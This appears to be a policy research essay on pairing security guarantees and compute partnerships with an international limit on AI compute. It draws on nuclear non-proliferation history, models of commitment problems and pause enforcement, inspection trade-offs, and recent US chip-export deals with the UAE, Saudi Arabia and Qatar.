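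In mid-1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador in Seoul that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one, as well as American nuclear weapons on its territory. President Carter eventually abandoned his plan to withdraw American forces, but South Korea kept violating nuclear safeguards (the rules that let inspectors track nuclear material) into the early 1980s.

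This case fits poorly with Reiter's finding about hosted weapons, since South Korea hosted them throughout. It also suggests why his comparison might miss the importance of troops. The United States stations troops mainly in dangerous places, where interest in a bomb is high to begin with, and the South Koreans worried about losing troops they already had. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Hal Brands similarly wonders how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from the American guarantee and how much from the forces behind it.

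Lanoszka's main conclusion is that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it. If the same is true of AI, security guarantees would support a compute limit most in countries that, unlike Japan and South Korea, have not yet started national AI programmes.

### Reassurance or pressure

An ally may stay within a limit because it feels safe or because it fears how its protector would respond if it broke the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Don’t Let American Allies Go Nuclear* estimates that perhaps 40 more countries could build nuclear weapons if they chose to. It attributes the restraint of the American allies among them partly to the credibility of US commitments and partly to US pressure on those that showed an interest.

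Some scholars think American pressure was the main reason for restraint. Lanoszka discusses Gene Gerzhoy, who argues that American threats to abandon allies curbed their nuclear ambitions, and Nicholas Miller, who argues that the threat of sanctions deterred other countries after Washington had suppressed the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Lanoszka doubts both claims. Washington acted quietly against South Korea and Taiwan, so other governments may not have known about the pressure, and both countries later resumed suspicious work. He also asks how threatening to abandon an ally could curb nuclear ambitions that arose from its fear of abandonment.

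A threat to leave if the ally builds a bomb also implies a promise to stay if it does not. An ally that believes both the threat and the promise can keep its protection by not building one. If the protector is leaving anyway, as in Carter's plan, nothing the ally does will help. But an ally that hears repeated threats may reasonably come to doubt the promise as well.

Lanoszka thinks a protector's best leverage is economic and technological. In South Korea, Washington threatened to stop the supply of a reactor, which it could do without inviting an attack from the North. This supports the earlier suggestion that a government would find a threat to withhold chips more believable than a threat to leave it undefended. It also means the security guarantee was arguably not the most effective part of the South Korean bargain.

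Protectors restrain their partners only if they care enough about the limit to apply pressure. Pakistan was an important partner against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and, as Verdier notes, went on receiving American military aid until 1990, although it was working on a bomb. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had said that Washington still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States might likewise overlook a partner's excess data centres if it needed that partner against China.

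The two explanations imply different orders of negotiation. If reassurance produces restraint, the protector has to make its promise believable before the ally signs and keep it believable afterwards. If pressure produces restraint, the ally first has to become dependent on its protector, and early partnerships would be useful mainly for creating that dependence. A government that understood this might want a guarantee but refuse to rely on its protector's chips.

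Guarantees also need maintenance. "Many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today" are under the American nuclear umbrella, according to Dalton (2026), who lists Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among the friendly countries with some public debate about acquiring them. In 2023, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke of his country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, attributes such talk mainly to North Korea's arsenal and partly to doubts about the United States. The Washington Declaration of April 2023, which promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear planning, calmed the debate somewhat but did not end it.

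All these countries remain in the treaty. If they pursued a bomb, they would risk an explicit loss of American protection, a point War on the Rocks makes about Poland and South Korea. Even a weakening guarantee may therefore restrain them for as long as they think it is worth keeping.

### Collusion between the superpowers

The protectors also had to restrain themselves. The United States would have weakened only its own side if it had stopped its allies from getting nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union helped its own allies get them.

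Political scientists have usually explained the treaty either as a grand bargain, which most countries accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel, which the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that it needed elements of both. The superpowers had to work together to coerce some countries, but they could do so only because most others complied willingly.

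Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 40 countries could build a bomb, stopping an unwilling one takes 3 units of resources, and preventing any new nuclear powers is worth 30 units to each superpower. If all 40 were unwilling, stopping them would take 120 units, or 60 from each superpower, which is more than either would spend. If 36 complied willingly, stopping the other four would take only 12 units, or 6 from each. The willing countries have their own reason to want this policing, since many of them would reconsider complying if a neighbour got the bomb.

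Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded because of trouble within their own alliances. France and China became much harder for their superpower allies to manage once they had nuclear weapons or were about to get them, and both superpowers concluded that further spread, even to friends, would reduce their influence. Coe and Vaynman documented how the superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the treaty. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and found support for their predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, a stronger claim than most earlier statistical studies support. Governments may hide their reactions, however, as Washington tried to do in South Korea and Taiwan, which weakens this kind of evidence.

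The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same review forum as Brands, does not think French and Chinese behaviour was the main cause. He argues that Moscow worried mostly about West Germany, and that Washington changed course when the Soviet Union became able to strike American territory. From then on, an ally that could start a nuclear war was a danger to the United States itself.

This disagreement matters for proposals to begin with a US–China agreement on compute. Coe and Vaynman's account implies that the two governments might cooperate once partners with advanced AI became hard to control. Nuti's implies that they would cooperate only if they felt roughly equally vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a large American lead will make limits easier to negotiate. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, asks whether China will share the Soviet Union's interest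 in colluding with Washington over nuclear weapons, a question that also applies to AI.

A single dominant superpower may enforce the treaty better than two equal ones. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War gave countries outside the treaty opportunities to evade superpower pressure, and that American dominance after 1991 greatly strengthened the campaign against proliferation. Ratifications in Verdier's data jumped during the 1990s, which is consistent with this argument, though he attributes the jump partly to renewed agreement among nuclear suppliers.

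Cooperation has since weakened. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and both Russia and China once supported sanctions on North Korea. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Quincy Institute, January 2026) describes how both now obstruct such measures, and dates much of the change in Russian policy to America's withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sanctions do less damage when a country can turn to another great power for trade.

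### The fleet that held up the treaty

NATO's proposed Multilateral Force is the clearest case of a security arrangement delaying the treaty. The version Washington promoted from 1963 would have given NATO 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several member countries. The United States would have kept a veto over the use of the missiles. American officials saw the fleet as a way to prevent proliferation, because they hoped a share in it would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb.

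Moscow saw the proposed NATO fleet as a way to give West Germany a say over the use of nuclear weapons. In December 1964, Johnson stopped pressing allies to join the fleet, but his government kept the option open. An American draft of the treaty in August 1965 would have allowed a shared NATO force, while a Soviet draft the next month ruled one out. The talks made little progress on this point until late 1966, when Washington abandoned the idea and the two sides quickly agreed on the treaty's central promises.

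Those promises forbid the nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They do not mention the American bombs already in Europe, some of which allied aircraft would have dropped in a war. The United States held that it had transferred nothing, because the bombs stayed in American custody in peacetime, and that the treaty would no longer apply once it and its allies had decided to go to war. Soviet negotiators knew of this interpretation and did not challenge it. West Germany got a seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where members discussed how the alliance might use its nuclear weapons, but did not become a co-owner of them.

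The episode partly supports critics of security partnerships, because an arrangement that would have reassured West Germany alarmed the Soviet Union, and negotiators had to drop it before they could agree on a limit. Nuti adds that earlier American nuclear sharing had increased Western Europeans' interest in nuclear weapons and had sometimes left American control over the weapons dangerously weak.

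But the United States did not have to dissolve NATO or bring its bombs home. Negotiators could accept an existing arrangement that left control with a recognised nuclear power. They rejected a new one that might have moved control towards a country that had none. Governments therefore have an incentive to complete a partnership before talks on a limit begin, since an existing arrangement may survive talks that would block a proposed one.

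The compromise still causes resentment. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, reports that China, Russia and countries in the Global South criticise American guarantees as undermining the non-proliferation regime. The treaty's vague wording made agreement possible in 1968 but has allowed opponents to dispute it ever since.

### India's exception

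The US–India nuclear agreement came long after the treaty. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998, and suppliers refused most nuclear trade with it because it did not accept inspections at all its facilities. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they planned to allow this trade. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, tighten its export controls, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

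Congress changed US law in 2006. The United States then had to persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, to exempt India from their common rule. The group decides by consensus, and members including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted. It granted the exemption in September 2008, and the United States and India signed their agreement the following month.

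Supporters could say that the deal extended the rules to a country that was never going to join the treaty. India would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed, which they refused to do. The agreement brought inspectors into more Indian reactors and gave India a stake in controlling exports, and no member left the treaty in response.

Critics replied that India had received the main civilian benefit of treaty membership without giving up its weapons. Imported fuel for its power stations could also free Indian uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and Washington refused. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan without seeking an exemption, saying that an earlier contract covered them. Pakistan has cited the Indian deal as a reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

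Verdier's arithmetic shows why exceptions can spread. In the earlier example, a reward of 4 for joining and a penalty of 2 for staying out were just enough to persuade a state that would otherwise gain 6 by arming. If that state expected to be exempt from the penalty, the reward alone would fall 2 short. If it also expected to get the reward without joining, it would have no reason to join.

The exception seems to have done little damage to the treaty's membership, probably because nearly every country had already joined and few outsiders were important enough to expect similar treatment. It probably did more damage to cooperation among suppliers. A similar exception would be much more dangerous if it were made while governments were still deciding whether to accept a compute limit, because many of them could wait to see whether they might get an exception too.

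### Where chips differ from bombs

An American guarantee could substitute for an ally's own bomb because the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and the treaty allowed it to keep them. The treaty recognised the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, calls them "legacy members". A strict compute limit would exempt no country in this way, so the protector could not offer ever better AI as a substitute for the ally's own.

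Most countries that joined the nuclear treaty had never built nuclear weapons, and they could keep their armies, power stations and industries. A country that joined a compute limit, however, might have to close an existing AI programme, and its companies and investors would notice the loss at once.

Civilian and military uses were also easier to separate for nuclear technology than they are for AI. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Although the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, the treaty could promise members civilian nuclear energy while forbidding weapons. A ceiling on large training runs would restrict peaceful uses of AI along with military ones. A security guarantee therefore removes less of the motive for seeking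 compute than it did for seeking nuclear weapons, which governments wanted mostly for security and prestige.

A ceiling as low as MIRI's would require several protected countries to give up compute they have already built. The closest nuclear precedent would then be Ukraine, which agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads left on its territory. In return, it received written security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia invaded twenty years later.

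## Can promises hold while AI shifts the balance of power?

Russia gave Ukraine security assurances in 1994 and broke them once its government expected to gain by doing so. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if the state making it may later gain by breaking it. The problem is worst when power is shifting, because a state that expects to grow stronger also expects to have less reason to keep its word.

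Suppose two equally strong countries are dividing territory, trade and influence worth 100. Each could expect 50 from a war, minus 10 in losses, so both do better by splitting the 100 equally. Now suppose one will have far better AI in a year and could then win any war. It may offer to keep the equal split for good, and it wants the other to believe this, since it would also lose from a war now. But next year it could take nearly everything just by threatening to fight. The other country has to compare the 40 it can expect from fighting now with whatever the stronger one chooses to leave it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites political scientist Robert Powell's finding that bargaining can fail and lead to war in this way even when each side knows everything about the other.

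A perceived shift in power can cause trouble even if it isn't real. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that governments can count planes and missiles but cannot reliably measure AI capabilities, so two rivals could easily disagree about who is ahead. Fearon doubts that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

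One response is to make the promises early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after advanced AI arrives. The United States and China might agree now to share power whoever wins, but the winner would have no incentive to share it afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a proposal in which the promise comes after one AI power is dominant. That power would promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs, and to share the benefits of superintelligence, in return for their giving up the technology. Other countries might accept because they had little choice, but they would be relying on a state that no longer needed anything from them. An early agreement is easier to reach, though it still needs something to make the winner honour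 it.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first to stop it from gaining one. Most of Patell and Guest's methods attach some cost to the promise. The table uses their four types of cost.

| Type of cost | When the promiser pays | Example | Effect on a leader that wants to dominate |
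|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Restrains it if the penalty exceeds the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | None |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | None |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Chips that a third country holds as security | Restrains it if the loss exceeds the gain from dominance |

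Sunk and installment costs fail to reassure a rival because a government with bad intentions would accept them too. Suppose avoiding a war now is worth 30 to a peaceful leader, who would therefore accept a cost of up to 30 to reassure the rival. An aggressive leader would also avoid the war and could then gain another 100 by dominating everyone, so that leader would accept a cost of up to 130. An aggressive leader would match any cost a peaceful one would accept, so the rival can't use these costs to tell them apart.

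The other two types instead make breaking the promise worse for the leader than keeping it. In this example, the penalty has to be at least 100. Even an aggressive leader will then keep its promise, so its rival does not need to know which kind of leader it faces.

A penalty that large is hard to find, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish cheating by refusing to deal with the cheater later, but a country that dominated the world could ignore them. A financial penalty could also become a weaker deterrent. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a $500 billion deposit would matter about a tenth as much.

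Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising options, and their best example uses compute. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An ordinary deposit eventually has to go back to its owner, so an aggressive leader could wait until then to break a promise. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could still use them. It might try to retake them by force, but it would then have to attack both the host and its main victim at once.

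The paper also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination impossible instead of only deterring it. For instance, developers could build AI systems that were unable to design new weapons, or that refused to design them for anyone. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A system that passed every test might still help to build a successor without the same restrictions, or make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons. Rivals would also need to know that no unrestricted systems existed, which might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States. A government willing to allow that would already have accepted much of the inspection that a compute limit needs, and the limit might prevent the decisive lead from arising.

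Then there is the type-shift problem, in which the promiser's intentions change. A peaceful government may lose an election, or become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back from war only if

p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a peaceful leader turns aggressive, c is what a war now would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if the leader dominated it. If c is 30 and V is 100, the rival can tolerate a 30 per cent chance. Suppose each American presidential election carries a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government. The chance that at least one of the next four does so is 34 per cent, which is already too high.

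Patell and Guest suggest refreshing the reassurance through regular diplomacy and strengthening congressional control over the use of force, so that a new president could not easily act alone. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that leadership transitions or social unrest can also help, because the uncertainty they create can enable arms control between adversaries.

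The outlook improves if the rival doubts the threat. China might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it against China. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, well below the 30 per cent in the example. Modest measures might then keep the fear from growing, and they might not need to be permanent if China expected to catch up. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be adequate but several together might be. They admit that their stronger proposals, such as the chip deposit, are far outside current policy.

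### Promises to allies

Patell and Guest write about reassuring rivals, so applying their work to allies requires inference. An ally needs to believe its protector's promises to defend it and not to dominate it.

The credibility of a promise of defence depends on who leads in AI. Patell and Guest note that a state with a decisive advantage could easily make credible threats, because it could fight with very little risk. Defending Japan would be easy for the United States if it had such an advantage, but could be ruinous if China had it. Suppose an ally thinks China has a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the United States, and that the American promise is 90 per cent reliable if the United States stays ahead and 30 per cent reliable if it doesn't. The promise is then only 66 per cent reliable overall, even if it is sincere today.

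Sunk and installment costs probably work better as signals to allies than to rivals. Patell and Guest take their example of a foreign base from the political scientist Kai Quek, who used it to show how a state can signal that it will defend the host country. A protector that never intended to fight would normally have little reason to pay for a base, but it might do so to persuade the ally to sign a compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists security among the benefits that could attract members. The more valuable an ally's signature is, the more an insincere protector gains by pretending, and the less the ally can infer from what the protector spends.

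A U.S. ally will find it harder than a rival will to get a believable promise that the United States will not dominate it. Patell and Guest argue that the United States has reason to show restraint because a frightened rival might start a war. Japan is not going to attack the United States to stop it from building superintelligence, so Washington has less reason to reassure Japan than to reassure China.

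If American chips were housed in Japan, Japan could seize them, but a country that relied on American troops might not dare to. A say in decisions might be more useful. Belfield mentions that a joint AI project could require all participating states to agree on any decision. Each ally could then block any use of the project's AI that threatened it, at least until the United States built another system elsewhere.

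These difficulties are a reason to bring guarantees and a limit into force together. A guarantee signed years before a limit has to survive elections and a changing balance of power, so the ally will trust it less. If the limit slowed the shift in power, the ally could rely more on the same guarantee.

### Gan's model of a pause

A compute limit is also a promise, and power can shift while the limit is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other in AI. Both agree to stop advancing their AI but continue safety research, and each can cheat.

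The follower normally advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, which at first account for 81 per cent of its progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. During those 12 months, which Gan calls the response window, the leader has a chance to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

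The later in the pause a secret programme starts, the less time it needs to catch up, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. It would close the same gap in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need only 5.7 months. An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

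To find out whether the countries would keep to the pause, Gan gives each possible outcome a value, which is the same for both.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes discovery for the whole window. If inspectors find out in time, its rival restarts and both end up racing, for a value of 1.0. Let w be the length of the window and t the average time that inspectors need to discover cheating. The chance of escaping is e^(−w/t), and cheating does not pay if

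e^(−w/t) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that w/t must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors can take 31 months on average. They would then catch a cheat in time only 32 per cent of the time, but the cheat stands to lose more than it stands to gain, so this is enough to deter it.

Faster discovery costs more. In Gan's example, each country pays 27/t for inspection, where t is the average discovery time in months. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will pay more than 1.5, which means the average cannot fall below 18 months. The pause therefore needs a window of at least 0.383 × 18, or 6.89 months.

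| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average discovery time needed (months) | Value of the pause after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months. From then on, inspection good enough to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains by cooperating, so both would rather race. If inspection cost half as much, they could keep cooperating through month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause would be close enough to its end that a cheater could not catch up in time. If inspection cost twice as much, they could not start cooperating at all. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation could last only 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

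A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it would depend on its own research and would not slow down as the gap closed. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not begin a pause at Gan's standard cost, but they could at half that cost.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan takes a few target figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. With two countries racing, Gan's figure is 80 per cent. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the rival would know it. A government that was extremely afraid of AI might therefore be the least able to enforce a pause, despite wanting one most. The threat becomes believable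 only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The dates depend heavily on chosen values, some of which Gan says no evidence supports. Racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible. The model assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years would lose its lead but still reach the most advanced AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

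The result about chips is more robust because it does not depend on the exact values. The window shrinks because compute grows, so a limit that also stopped compute growth would remove this cause. This is a reason to limit hardware as well as training runs, especially in a pause as long as Plan A's five years.

### Partnerships and the response window

Gan's model contains no alliances and starts when the pause begins, so it cannot show whether security partnerships should come before a pause. It does suggest some ways they could matter.

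Partners that kept advanced chips from the follower would probably lengthen the window, but only slightly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's methods raises it to 14.9. On these figures, partners that handle American models would help more by guarding them against theft than by refusing to sell chips. Gan leaves out the cost of such measures and any resentment they might cause.

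A partnership that supplied chips could have the opposite effect. An ally with few chips and no leading developer can't break out. But if it received half the leader's compute and learned to use it well enough to stay six months behind without copying, it could catch up in about six months, too little time for a pause at Gan's standard cost. Every other country would need to monitor each ally in this position. The danger would be smaller if the supplier kept control of the chips, or if inspectors could see what the ally did with them.

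Partnerships may also affect how much the follower wants a pause. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the future if both race. If the leader instead expects 55 per cent, the pause lasts only until month 10.8, and if it expects 60 per cent, only until month 2.9. So if America's partnerships improved its chances in a race with China, they would make China less likely to keep to a pause.

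The earlier table of Chinese choices was more hopeful because worse prospects in an open race gave China a reason to want a limit. The results differ because the table held the value of mutual restraint constant, while Gan assumes that a pause preserves the shares each country would have had in a race. A stronger American position therefore improves the prospects for a limit in the table but worsens them under Gan's assumption. Negotiators could move closer to the situation in the table by offering the weaker side better terms than it could win by racing, as the Washington treaty did when it barred new American fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

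The model's 18.9-month response window begins only once both countries have stopped, so it is not a deadline for signing a treaty. If they spend two years on partnerships first, their AI will advance along with their stock of chips, and the window could end up longer or shorter. The model is more relevant to plans that begin with a US–China pause and bring in other countries later. Governments following such a plan would be negotiating while the window shrank, and might need to finish within a year or two unless they had also stopped the growth of compute.

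### What inspectors might learn

Gan counts only the money and effort that inspection takes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the information inspection gives away is usually a bigger problem. Inspectors who can show that a country is obeying a limit may also learn how to attack that country.

A deal therefore needs inspection that is thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the other side would do better to exploit what it had learned. Suppose deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. If any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance would reveal too much, no deal is possible. If that limit is 80 per cent, an inspection with a chance between 60 and 80 per cent will work. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible,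 however tempting it was to cheat.

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, a state refuses inspection to protect its position in a conflict, and others cannot infer from its refusal whether it is arming. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq, in the talks between the world wars and in the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. But the office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspections of his palaces would have revealed his security arrangements to a government that was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and many American officials concluded that he must have weapons.

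Between the wars, a security guarantee gave Britain a reason to refuse the inspections that disarmament needed. Britain had promised at Locarno to help France if Germany attacked, and this promise was supposed to make disarmament easier. But in the early 1930s, British officials knew that their stocks of war material were dangerously low. They opposed inspection partly because it would show France the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, and France would then see that the guarantee was worth very little.

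A similar problem could arise in an ally's data centre, although this is an inference, since Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI. Suppose Japan agreed to a compute limit and Chinese inspectors visited a Japanese site full of American chips. They might learn how to disable its power supply, or see Japan's military work with the United States. They might also discover that the United States had provided much weaker AI defences than promised. Even if Japan accepted these risks, Washington might block the inspection. China would then have to judge whether the refusal was meant to protect military secrets or hide a forbidden training run.

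The danger of exposure adds to the resource cost of inspection. If that danger were as large for each country as the resource cost in Gan's example, the total burden of inspection would in effect double, and the pause could not begin.

Negotiators have solved this problem before. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

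*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a comparable measure for chips. Engineers could restrict how much data passes in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code, so they would learn less about what the chips were doing. An alternative is to re-run a sample of a data centre's work on computers that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart admit these would be hard to provide.

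Third parties could also inspect, but a government may suspect them of working for its enemy. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. An ally might be especially suspicious of an agency that the United States and China ran together.

Scher and Thiergart add that inspection is easier when compute is concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate. They give export controls as one way to keep it concentrated. Compute partnerships tend to spread it, but they would complicate inspection less if the partners used their chips mainly to run existing models and installed the data restrictions while building the data centres, before much secret work was under way there.

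## Would today's compute partnerships fit under a limit?

Since 2025 the United States has agreed to let Gulf states import several hundred thousand advanced AI chips. Under a compute limit that applied only to training, the data centres could still use existing models to answer users' questions. But the security terms of these deals are mostly meant to keep Chinese companies from getting access to the chips, and they provide little information about how anyone else uses them.

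### From general caps to separate deals

Before these deals, the United States tried to govern chip exports with a general rule, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. All other countries faced caps. According to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a country in this last group could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large American cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met security and reporting requirements and kept most of their AI chips in the United States.

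The diffusion rule set the same numerical ceiling for most of the world. It was not a shared limit, but negotiators of a later treaty could have started from that number.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East stayed in place (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Gulf states therefore still needed American permission to buy large numbers of chips, and Washington could bargain with each separately.

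Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned against this approach a few days earlier. They expected officials to get stuck in dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, and then either give away valuable technology for little or block exports by accident. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading Emirati AI company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred to keep the groups of countries and use chips to bargain within them.

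### What the Gulf states agreed to

The United Arab Emirates has the broadest access. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a preliminary agreement of May 2025 that would reportedly let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Approvals were much smaller at first. In 2025 the United States authorised the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

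In July 2026 BIS went much further. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its rule in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence, and sets no limit on the number. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and both companies will have to reapply if they have not become American companies by then. Export control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know how the two companies could meet it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

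The Emirates gave money and military support in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's help in the American war against Iran, its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres, and its commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. The July rule does not require the Emirates to restrain their AI development, whereas Belfield's proposal would make access to chips depend on how a country regulated frontier AI.

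Less is public about Saudi Arabia's compute partnerships. Chavez describes two projects with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. In one, Amazon would run the cloud services. In the other, Humain would own and operate its own data centres, beginning with 18,000 Nvidia chips. As of October 2025, neither project had a published security agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42. The American and Saudi governments signed a memorandum on AI the following month.

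Qatar's deal is the newest. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) promises export approval for up to 300,000 chips through 2028. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the department's current name for AI.) The announcement says that Qatar accepted strict security requirements, as other countries in the region had, but it does not include the text of those requirements.

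The table compares the three countries. Terms marked "expected" are those Chavez listed in October 2025, before the governments had settled the details.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 35,000 chips approved in 2025; no ceiling for approved users since July 2026 | 35,000 chips approved in 2025 | Up to 300,000 chips |
| Location and operators | Sites in the Emirates run by the government, G42, Core42 and American companies | Saudi sites run by Humain and Amazon | Qatari sites: 100,000 chips for the state company QAI, 200,000 for American companies |
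| Reporting | Expected: logs of use | Expected: logs of use | Checks on customers; details not public |
| Inspection | An American export control officer works in the country; expected: American inspection rights | Expected: American inspection rights | BIS monitors compliance; methods not public |
| Limits on users | Approved users only; expected: no Chinese technology or staff | Expected: no Chinese technology or staff | Rules on physical and remote access; text not public |
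| Duration | To 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; no end date for the others | Not public | Through 2028 |
| Exit | BIS can amend its rule | Not public | Not public |
| Clause on a later international limit | None in the July rule | None public | None in the announcement |

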